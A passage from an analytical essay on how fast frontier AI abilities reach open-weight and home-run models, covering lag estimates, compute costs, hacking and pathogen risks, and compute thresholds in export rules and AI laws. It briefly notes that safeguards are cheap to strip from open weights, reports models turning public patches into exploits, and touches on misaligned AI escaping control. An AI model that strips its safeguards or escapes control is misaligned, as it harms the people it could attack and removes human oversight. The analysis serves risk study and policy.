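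The length of the lag depends on the meaning of "significantly". To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI redrew its data at random many times, and it counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the draws. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Six months seems the better figure, because the average gap was 8 points and Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is almost seven months of progress.

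The length of the lag depends heavily on how it is counted. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Its lag is eight months if counted from GPT-5's release and five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro's.

Other measurements fall in a similar range. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag for a model that CAISI, an American agency, tested in April. By July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest figures, based on how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's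 Ergo was 177.

The measured lag is longer on tests that developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same contrast. On the public GPQA Diamond, it scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Tuning to public tests explains only part of this contrast. Strong models also now score so close to 100% on GPQA Diamond that it can hardly separate them. Both effects make the lag look shorter on public benchmarks than it is.

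Hacking is the dangerous ability with the most direct measurements. AISI reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model scored as well as frontier models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Neither result shows how quickly open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that AISI saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

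*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests that this jump may take longer to copy. Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models, and The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason. This is plausible because a model trained on another model's answers gets little practice in whatever those answers leave out. If AI companies block their models from writing exploits, for example, rivals can't collect worked examples from those models.

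Frontier abilities take longer to reach home computers than to reach open-weight models in general, because the models must also be shrunk. In 2025, open-weight models of any size were about three months behind the frontier, and models that fit on one gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind, so shrinking took roughly 3 to 9 months. This estimate is crude because the two studies used different scores. Adding it to the 8 to 10 months by which open-weight models lag on private tests gives 11 to 19 months. For abilities that developers cannot tune for, a year to a year and a half is probably a safer guess than "less than a year", but it is still far less than five years.

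### Running the large model itself

A small model that matches an older, larger one on an exam can still be worse at other things. Large models can store more facts, so they are likely to do better on obscure questions that no benchmark includes. Someone who wants all of the older model's abilities needs that model itself, and the main obstacle to running it on a consumer device is memory.

At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the parameters alone take up this much:

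| Model | Year | Parameters | Memory at about 4 bits | 32 GB gaming cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8.2 billion | 4.4 GB | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 95 GB | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 362 GB | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 970 GB | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,510 GB | 48 |

The GPT-4 figure is the one Epoch AI uses, and the Kimi K3 figure comes from Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

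Buterin's five-year figure was right for GPT-3. OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, but Meta released a model of the same size in 2022, and by May 2024 that model would have fitted in the memory of the best MacBook Pro. GPT-4 will probably take longer than five years. In May 2026, more than three years after GPT-4's release, the best MacBook Pro could hold only about 13% of a model that size.

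Memory on gaming cards grows slowly too. The RTX 5090 has a third more memory than the RTX 4090. At that rate, it would take more than 13 generations, or more than 26 years at two years per generation, before a single card could hold Kimi K3. This is a poor forecast because manufacturers could add memory much faster if enough customers wanted to run AI at home, but nothing in the record so far supports an estimate of five years.

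People who can wait can run models that don't fit in their computer's memory. Many of the largest models use mixture of experts, so a computer can keep most of the network on its disk and load pieces as needed. *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4* describes trillion-parameter models running this way on a Mac with 96 gigabytes of memory. Disks are much slower than memory, so the answers come slowly. The delay may not matter for a single difficult question, but it would be a serious problem for an AI agent working through thousands of steps.

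### Training from scratch

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025, fits on a gaming card. It matched or beat o1-mini on three of the four scores that Epoch AI collected for both. On the fourth, LM Arena, it scored 1,330 points to o1-mini's 1,335. According to Epoch AI, training gpt-oss-20b took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The gaming card from the earlier calculations would have needed 183 years to train it.

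By the lag formula from the previous section, if methods improve sixfold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, one card could train such a model in a year's running time about 2.5 years after August 2025. If methods improve only twofold a year, the figure is 5.5 years. Counted from the release of o1-mini, the lag is between 3.4 and 6.4 years. A laptop could run a model with the same ability, trained by somebody else, less than nine months after that release.

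Five years is therefore a fair guess for training a model of o1-mini's level at home, though the earlier cautions about memory and experiments still apply. The calculation also assumes that the home developer has the training data. If a larger model wrote some of that data, the calculation leaves out the compute used for the larger model, and the small model is not quite trained "from scratch".

For most misuse, the relevant lag is the time until a small model can match a frontier model's ability, because criminals don't care which model they use as long as it works. The same lag applies to people who want to modify a model, because removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Whether such people can do serious harm with abilities a year or so behind the frontier is a separate question.

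Building new systems depends on training. Even if a hobbyist in 2030 could train a model as good as o1-mini, it would be no better than models anyone can download today. Going beyond the frontier requires more compute than the frontier companies use, or much better methods, so hardware limits can keep most people from doing it long after older models have become widely available.

### What could make the lag longer

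The memory in an AI-capable computer has become more expensive. Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 graphics card at under $2,500 in August 2025. Keenable's *The RTX 5090 is 2026's fastest gaming card* reports a median listing price near $4,700 in August 2026, against a recommended price of $1,999. Competition from AI data centres for memory chips is probably part of the reason. That price keeps out many hobbyists but would not stop a criminal gang. The more lasting effect may be that manufacturers put less memory in ordinary laptops and phones, which would limit the size of model that most people can run.

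Long tasks are a bigger obstacle, because an agent that works for hours processes an enormous amount of text. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A home computer that handled 100 tokens a second would need more than 11 days to use the full allowance. In practice it would be faster, since much of the total is input, which computers process faster than they generate output. But a data centre can also run many attempts at once, which a gaming card can't do.

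The models themselves may also be weaker at long tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and nearly seven on the network attack, though AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The evaluation group METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of only 4.4 months, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, the lag would disappear, so it is too early to count on long tasks as a lasting barrier.

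Anyone who can't run a long task at home can rent the hardware. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' prices. At these prices, the compute needed for long tasks is a weak barrier to misuse in general. But it does push users towards companies, which a government can find and regulate in a way it can't with laptops.

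Frontier developers can lengthen the lag by keeping models to themselves. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and its figures exclude those models. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the measured lag is four months but the real one is ten. Withholding a model also makes it much harder to distil, because rivals cannot collect its answers, though they can still develop the same ability on their own.

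An end to open releases would change the lag the most. Whether that happens depends on a few companies, many of them Chinese, and on their governments. There is little sign of it so far. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that a major American developer had returned to publishing weights, and that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it. If every developer stopped, the lag at the frontier would grow by about a month every month, except where someone stole or leaked a model. Home users would notice the change later, because people could still use the large open-weight models already in circulation to train smaller ones. The smaller models would keep improving until they had learned most of what they could from the larger ones.

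## Whether yesterday's abilities in many hands are dangerous

Frontier abilities seem to reach home computers within a year or two, but that matters only if premise 3 is right that some of them do harm once anyone can have them. By then the leading companies, and the defenders who use their models, will have better ones. That lead protects people against some dangers but hardly at all against others.

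### What cheaper compute does for rich and poor developers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper compute. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone gets a better model for the same money, including the developers who already had the best one.

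Suppose a model's performance rises by one level each time its developer's compute, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold. Suppose also that a dollar buys ten times as much adjusted compute each year, slightly more than the 7.8-fold combined gain calculated earlier. A rich developer spends $10 million on each training run and a poor one spends $10,000. At level 7, a model can do something dangerous.

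| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of level 7 | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Rich developer's level | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Poor developer's level | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The falling price in the top row is the access effect, which brings the poor developer to level 7 after three years, whatever the rich one does. The performance effect raises both developers equally, so the gap between them stays at three levels. If the rich developer also spent ten times as much by the third year, it would finish at level 11. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the leader may have reached a second, more dangerous ability by the time a smaller developer reaches the first.

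The example assumes that both developers learn of better methods at the same time and use only models they trained themselves. In practice, leaders keep some methods secret, which widens the gap. Published weights narrow it by much more than secrecy widens it, because they give the poor developer a model it could never have afforded to train. The measured lags are therefore months rather than three years.

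### Fixed and relative dangers

Call the attacker's level a and the defender's level d. A fixed danger arrives when the attacker reaches some threshold T:

a ≥ T

A relative danger arrives when the attacker is far enough ahead of the defender:

a − d ≥ m

Here m is the lead the attacker needs. It is negative where attack is easier than defence, because the attacker can then win while behind.

Suppose the poor developer in the example is the attacker and the rich developer is the defender. If the danger is fixed and T is 7, it arrives in year three. If the danger is relative and m is 0, it never arrives, because a − d stays at −3. If attack is so much easier than defense that m is −4, the poor developer could already do harm at the start. A defender's lead therefore prevents harm only when it is larger than the attacker's natural advantage.

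Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use chess to illustrate the difference. A cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, because human players have not improved nearly as fast as chess programs. The same phone would still lose to a better program on a larger computer. Fogelson and colleagues list automated phishing and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon among the dangers that may need only a fixed level of ability. They expect adapting to active defenders to require more than a fixed level.

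People who worry about AI escaping human control disagree about whether the danger is fixed or relative. It is fixed if one misaligned system at today's frontier level would be enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case cheaper compute will eventually let somebody careless build that system. If many well-behaved systems could contain a bad one, the danger is relative, and wide access might even help. Fogelson and colleagues describe both views without choosing between them.

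### Help with making a pathogen

Biology is the clearest candidate for a fixed danger. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts on some of its chemistry and biology tests. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months rather than years, so they can probably already give help of that quality.

A better model may not help the defender much. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If it did, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the cure, and a contagious disease would spread in the meantime.

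Some of the relevant tools also never needed much compute. According to Pilz and colleagues, DeepMind trained AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with only about 10^20 operations. The gaming card from the earlier calculations could do that many in 12 days. AlphaFold is not a weapon, but a harmful design tool that took the same amount of compute to train would use only 1/100,000 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so a limit on large training runs would not even delay it.

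This argument for premise 3 is weakest at the step from knowledge to a working pathogen. Even if a model answers questions better than an expert, a novice may not be able to follow its instructions in a laboratory. The novice also needs equipment and genetic material, and governments can restrict both even after the knowledge has spread. So attackers will get a model's help when the argument predicts, but it will lead to harm only if that help was what they lacked.

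### Flaws in Firefox

The danger from hacking seems to depend more on how attackers' models compare with defenders', because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, searched its own code for flaws with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that Epoch AI estimated was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (zero-days are flaws that attackers find before the software's maker does) concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

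If Mozilla finds and fixes every flaw that a weaker model could find, attackers with that model will find nothing to exploit. But the fixes must reach users before attackers get a model as good as Mozilla's. Open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind on hacking, so Mozilla would have about half a year to find the flaws and get the fixes to users with each new generation of models.

Attackers can shorten that period drastically by studying the fixes. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can appear there before users receive the update. Comparing the old code with the new shows roughly where the flaw was, which is much easier than finding it from scratch. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had found the same weakness using its own model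 Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 full attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish.

In these cases, the defender can have the better model and still lose, because repair is slow. A better defender can even increase the danger for a while, since each fix helps attackers find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Each one needs a fix that somebody has to install. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company normally withholds detailed bug reports for several months after a fix ships, because some users are slow to update. This helps less when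 a model can work out the flaw from the code.

Repairs can also fail. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on attacking and repairing software in five environments. The flaws had no public solutions, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments and lower in three. In a separate experiment, after a defender had stopped the original exploit, another one succeeded in 92 of 524 test periods (18%).

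That 18% is not an estimate for real software, because some of the periods cover half-finished repairs and many come from the same sessions. The balance between attack and repair also varied with the model. Of 209 publicly known flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 successfully attacked 167 but repaired only 120, while GPT-5.3-Codex attacked 161 and repaired 175. Heldt and colleagues' results give little support to any general claim that AI favors attackers or defenders.

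The speed of repairs may matter more than their average quality. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models unrepaired flaws as a queue in which the attackers targeting each flaw multiply until someone patches it. If their number doubled every week, a flaw left open for ten weeks would end up with about 500 times as many attackers as one left open for a week. A few slow repairs could then account for most of the harm. In this model, security can decline even when attackers and defenders improve by the same proportion.

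Hacking is still a fixed danger for weakly defended targets. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The best closed models completed it in six or seven. The simulation had no active defenders, and NIST concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. A dental practice that never updates its computers is in much the same position as the chess champion, because its defences stay the same while attackers improve.

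Larger organisations can fall behind too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because the tools lack standard quality checks, which attackers don't need. The relevant d is the level of the tools a hospital or power company actually uses, which may be far below the frontier.

### The forecast that small models will catch up

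So far the rich developer has kept its lead, but Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) forecast in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that it will lose most of that lead. They argue that returns to compute diminish so strongly that "meek" models, which have small, fixed budgets, will end up nearly as good as the best.

Their starting point is a scaling law for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

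L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of training operations, adjusted for better methods. No model can get below the 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The meek developer's training budget stays at $1,000. The leader's budget also starts at $1,000, in 2017, but grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold.

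With these numbers, the gap in loss grows to 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks. By year 10 it is 0.09, although the leader is spending over $300 million and the meek developer still only $1,000. By year 20 it is 0.01. The leader's budget would then exceed $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, so the spending trend must break well before that, which would help the meek developer catch up. The date of the largest gap is much less certain, since using an older version of the scaling law moves it from about three years to about ten.

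The forecast depends heavily on its measure of ability. It assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and that small differences in loss mean small differences in what the models can do. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold in contests where a slight edge decides who wins, or for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-written text. Developers now rely on such training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

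Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three of the original authors, later showed that whether two developers converge depends on the measure. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, they must eventually converge because both approach that limit. On a measure without a limit, they usually converge only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is extraordinarily slow.

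If a model fails on each step of a task with probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Suppose the meek model fails on 1% of steps and the leader on 0.1%. Their scores per step are 99% and 99.9%, but they can manage tasks of 69 and 693 steps. If both become ten times more reliable, the gap in scores shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, while the gap in task length grows from 624 steps to about 6,200.

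Some recent evidence supports convergence, but it is limited. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied ratings from LM Arena between July 2024 and September 2026. The leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and its advantage over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. But these developers did not keep their budgets fixed, so the ratings don't measure what $1,000 buys, and they reflect only the differences between models that voters notice.

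The forecast looks weaker for harder tasks. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, but Axios reports that it trailed both on a test of building exploits. Small models will probably catch up with large ones on exam questions and short tasks, but there is no good evidence yet that they will on long tasks.

Who is right hardly matters for a fixed danger, because the poor developer reaches the threshold either way. Convergence does matter for relative dangers, because it would remove the lead that defenders rely on. Safety would then depend on whether attack or defence is naturally easier in each field, and on how many copies of a model each side can run.

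### How many copies each side can run

A person with one gaming card can have the same model as a company and still get much less from it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gave agents different token allowances and measured the length of hacking task, in human working time, that they completed 80% of the time. Increasing the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised that length from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models. Newer models gained more than older ones, which is further evidence against convergence on long tasks.

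Extra compute does not help on every task. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute allowance. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. A shortage of compute should therefore limit hacking more than most other abilities.

A home computer running at the 100 tokens a second assumed earlier could need almost six days for 50 million tokens. AISI estimates that tasks which take a person a week need billions of tokens, and one billion could take that computer nearly four months. If a data centre had 100,000 chips and each served 30 copies of a small model, it could run three million copies at once, and no improvement in a hobbyist's model would make up for that difference in scale.

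Pilz and colleagues expect this advantage to last even if small models become as good as large ones, because the owners of data centres could still run more copies, or faster ones, for defence. That seems right, but defenders also need more copies, because they have to check all of their software while an attacker needs to find only one way in.

Limiting the number of copies of a model gives little protection against a fixed danger like help with a pathogen, where one copy and a patient user may be enough. It helps more against attacks that hit thousands of targets at once or must move faster than human defenders can respond.

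Small actors can also rent computing power, as long as companies are willing to serve them. At the prices AISI gave in July 2026, $1,000 would pay for about 840 full attempts at the simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro, or 21 with the more capable GLM-5.2. If prices fell 13-fold over the next year, the same money would buy more than 10,000 attempts with DeepSeek's model. Defenders would get the same discount, so the lower prices wouldn't help attackers outnumber them. But more people could afford any attack that needs a fixed number of attempts.

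## Rules that count computing operations, from supercomputer exports to AI laws

Restrictions on powerful computing need a threshold for what counts as powerful, usually a number of operations. That number goes out of date as hardware and methods improve. This happened with US export limits on supercomputers, and AI laws with thresholds based on training operations now face a similar problem.

### The supercomputer limits

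In the 1990s, an American company needed a licence to sell a fast computer to countries such as China, India or Russia, because their armed forces might use it. The government set the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), explained that MTOPS describe a machine's raw speed, which may differ from how fast it runs any given program.

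The President changed the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) put the total rise at nearly a thousandfold, so the first limit must have been around 200 MTOPS.

| Date | Speed above which an export needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1993 | about 200 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for most exports |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
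| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The figures from August 2000 onwards are for countries such as China and Russia. Countries of less concern had higher limits. The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) records a rise from 33,000 to 45,000 MTOPS for one such group, and by August 2002 that group needed no licences. Iran, Iraq and North Korea could buy almost nothing throughout.

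GAO found that after the 1996 change, licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters took over the government's job of screening buyers.

In 1999 the rule began to apply to desktop computers. Apple's Power Mac G4 was fast enough to need a licence for some countries, and Apple boasted in an advertisement that the US government classed it as a weapon. The government had already announced higher limits that July. GAO reported in 2000 that the government made such changes because machines at the old limits had become too widely available to control. GAO could not assess whether that justified the July increase.

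Faster hardware explains much of the rise. The government based its January 2002 limit on servers whose 32 Intel Itanium processors together came close to 190,000 MTOPS. That is about 6,000 MTOPS per processor, or three times the 1996 limit for a whole machine.

But the government also raised the limit before ordinary machines had passed it. To justify the 2002 increase, it named ten companies that it expected to sell the 32-processor servers early that year. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making one. Others had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such a powerful server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit. A limit on AI hardware could wear off early in the same way if regulators rely on chip sellers to tell them what is already common.

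Government departments disagreed about whether controls could still work. The State Department thought they could not, because a country could link many small computers into a powerful one. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 had concluded that such a cluster was less capable than a single fast machine. The State Department looks right in hindsight, since the largest AI data centres are clusters. But these clusters depend on very fast links between chips, so the Defense Department was right that linking ordinary computers together is not enough.

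It is hard to say how much the limits protected anyone. GAO found that the United States could not monitor how buyers in countries such as China used many of the computers, so nobody knew how the exports affected national security. GAO also noted that countries of concern had struggled to build computers of this class themselves, which suggests that the limits did deny them some computing power.

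Officials and manufacturers told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated measure. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced it with "adjusted peak performance", which counts high-precision calculations and adjusts for the type of processor. This measure is a poor fit for AI. The RTX 5090, for example, is an excellent AI chip but slow at high-precision calculations, so a rule that counts only those would rate it as mediocre. Regulators can therefore keep revising a rule's threshold and still be counting the wrong kind of calculation.

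### When a limit is worth having

The 1996 relaxation relied on a 1995 study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University. The study proposed a test that works for any rule of this kind.

The test compares two speeds. Call the first U, the speed of the most powerful computer that is too common to control. Call the second N, the speed that an important military use requires. A limit makes sense only if

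U < N

and the regulator should set it between the two. If the limit is below U, sellers have to apply for licences to export machines that the buyer could easily get elsewhere. If it is above N, the buyer can get a good enough machine without a licence. Once U has passed N for every use that matters, there is nowhere sensible to put the limit. U keeps rising, so someone has to repeat the test every few years, and Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject in 1998.

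The test is only as reliable as its two numbers, U and N, and GAO thought, in effect, that the 1995 study had established neither. GAO complained that the study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them.

Running AI models fails the test. Capable open-weight models already run on gaming cards, which are far too common to control, so a hardware limit cannot stop people from using them. Training a frontier model passes easily, because the gaming card from the earlier calculations would need over 3,000 years for a training run of 10^25 operations. But training small specialised models such as AlphaFold fails the test.

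In the 1990s ordinary computers got faster until they passed the limit. With AI, the gap between U and N is closing mainly because N is falling much faster than U is rising. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, it will be about 31 years before a single gaming card can perform 10^25 operations in a year. But if training methods improve sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about 8 × 10^21 in four years, and a gaming card from that time could perform that many within a year if it had enough memory.

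People at home are therefore very unlikely to cross a threshold of 10^25 operations in the next few decades. But training runs a thousand times smaller may still give them the abilities that worried the legislators.

### What the AI thresholds trigger

The AI laws now in force apply to the training of models rather than the sale of machines. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold.

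California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 computing operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Broadly, both laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

None of these laws bans a model merely for exceeding the threshold. Regulators mostly use the thresholds to decide which developers to watch, so the thresholds are much weaker measures than the export limits were and don't need to be as accurate. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, while regulators may not find out about a dangerous model below it until something goes wrong.

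### Too many models above the line

Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They forecast that 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10^26 operations. They expect each year to add more models than the year before. The true number could be higher. Epoch AI warns that its own projections probably leave out some models, because lesser-known ones often go undocumented once a threshold is far below the frontier.

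A government that issued 395 licences for fast computers in a single year may still struggle to review a few hundred models, because a safety assessment takes far more work to review than an export application and requires staff who could earn much more at the companies they regulate. The burden on developers seems bearable, since many of the models will come from the same few companies, which can reuse most of their documents. The more serious problem is that a model trained with 10^25 operations may be quite ordinary by 2028, and reviewing such models would leave regulators less time for the ones that might be dangerous.

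Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier. If it covered every new model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used in the largest training run so far, the median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would keep the workload manageable. Such a threshold suits dangers that depend on how a model compares with others. It works poorly for dangers that don't, such as help with making a pathogen, because it would stop covering new models of a dangerous size once a competitor had trained one more than ten times larger.

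A moving threshold also requires regulators to know the size of the largest run. Developers usually keep this size secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong, as Anthropic showed in December 2026.

### Capable models below the line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outside estimates had been far higher.

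This is a serious problem for the American thresholds. Lawmakers chose 10^26 operations to identify the most powerful models, and within a year or so one of the leading developers was building such models with fewer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same disclosure on the same day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as an example of what the threshold had left unregulated.

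According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, even if they don't need as much in any single run.

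So the frontier developers are still large, and a rule that counted all of a company's computing, or all of its chips, would easily cover Anthropic. In an analysis with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI suggests regulating whole organisations as one response to this problem. This seems the most promising response, because a company can move computing from one stage of development to another but would find it much harder to hide a data centre.

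The same analysis explains why the number of training operations became a less reliable measure of a model's ability. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a better model. Developers then found that a relatively small amount of reasoning training afterwards could improve a model more than a large amount of extra pretraining.

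Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which it thinks OpenAI probably built by giving GPT-4o reasoning training and letting it think for longer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard maths problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Epoch AI believes the scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used the same compute for more pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on the AIME 2024 maths competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

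The standard method of counting adds together the operations from pretraining and reasoning training, but it gives them equal weight. A model that used 9 × 10^24 operations in pretraining and another 5 × 10^23 in reasoning training would stay below the EU threshold, though it may be far more capable than a model that used 2 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and had no further training.

This gap may narrow. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At that rate, reasoning training that started at a tenth of pretraining compute would catch up within half a year. After that, it could not grow much faster than developers' total supply of chips, and large reasoning training runs would be enough on their own to push models over the threshold.

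Rules also leave some computing out of the total. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, regulators usually count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. When one model generates text to train another, rules differ on whether to count the compute used. The EU counts it, but President Biden's executive order, no longer in force, did not. This compute can be substantial. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Current rules also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

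A regulator could in principle add all these things to the total, but it would then have to decide how much of a large model's training to count toward each of the small models that learned from it. The total would still miss the effect of tools, because a model that can search the web and run programs does better than the same model without those tools, without any extra training operations.

Epoch AI distinguishes between more efficient pretraining and changes to the training process itself. If pretraining were only getting more efficient, regulators could respond by lowering their thresholds from time to time. Lowering a threshold helps much less when the training process changes, because nobody knows how much ability an operation adds at each stage or how the stages affect one another.

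Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold anyway. It called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than they do. Anthropic deserves some credit for asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models.

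If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for about 15 months of progress (ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.3 years). If it falls twofold a year, the lower threshold makes up for 3.3 years. The rule would also cover roughly twice as many models, since Kumar and Manning forecast a little over twice as many above 10^25 operations as above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Covering more models to gain that time seems worthwhile if the rule requires only testing and disclosure, but would be much harder to justify if the rule banned training.

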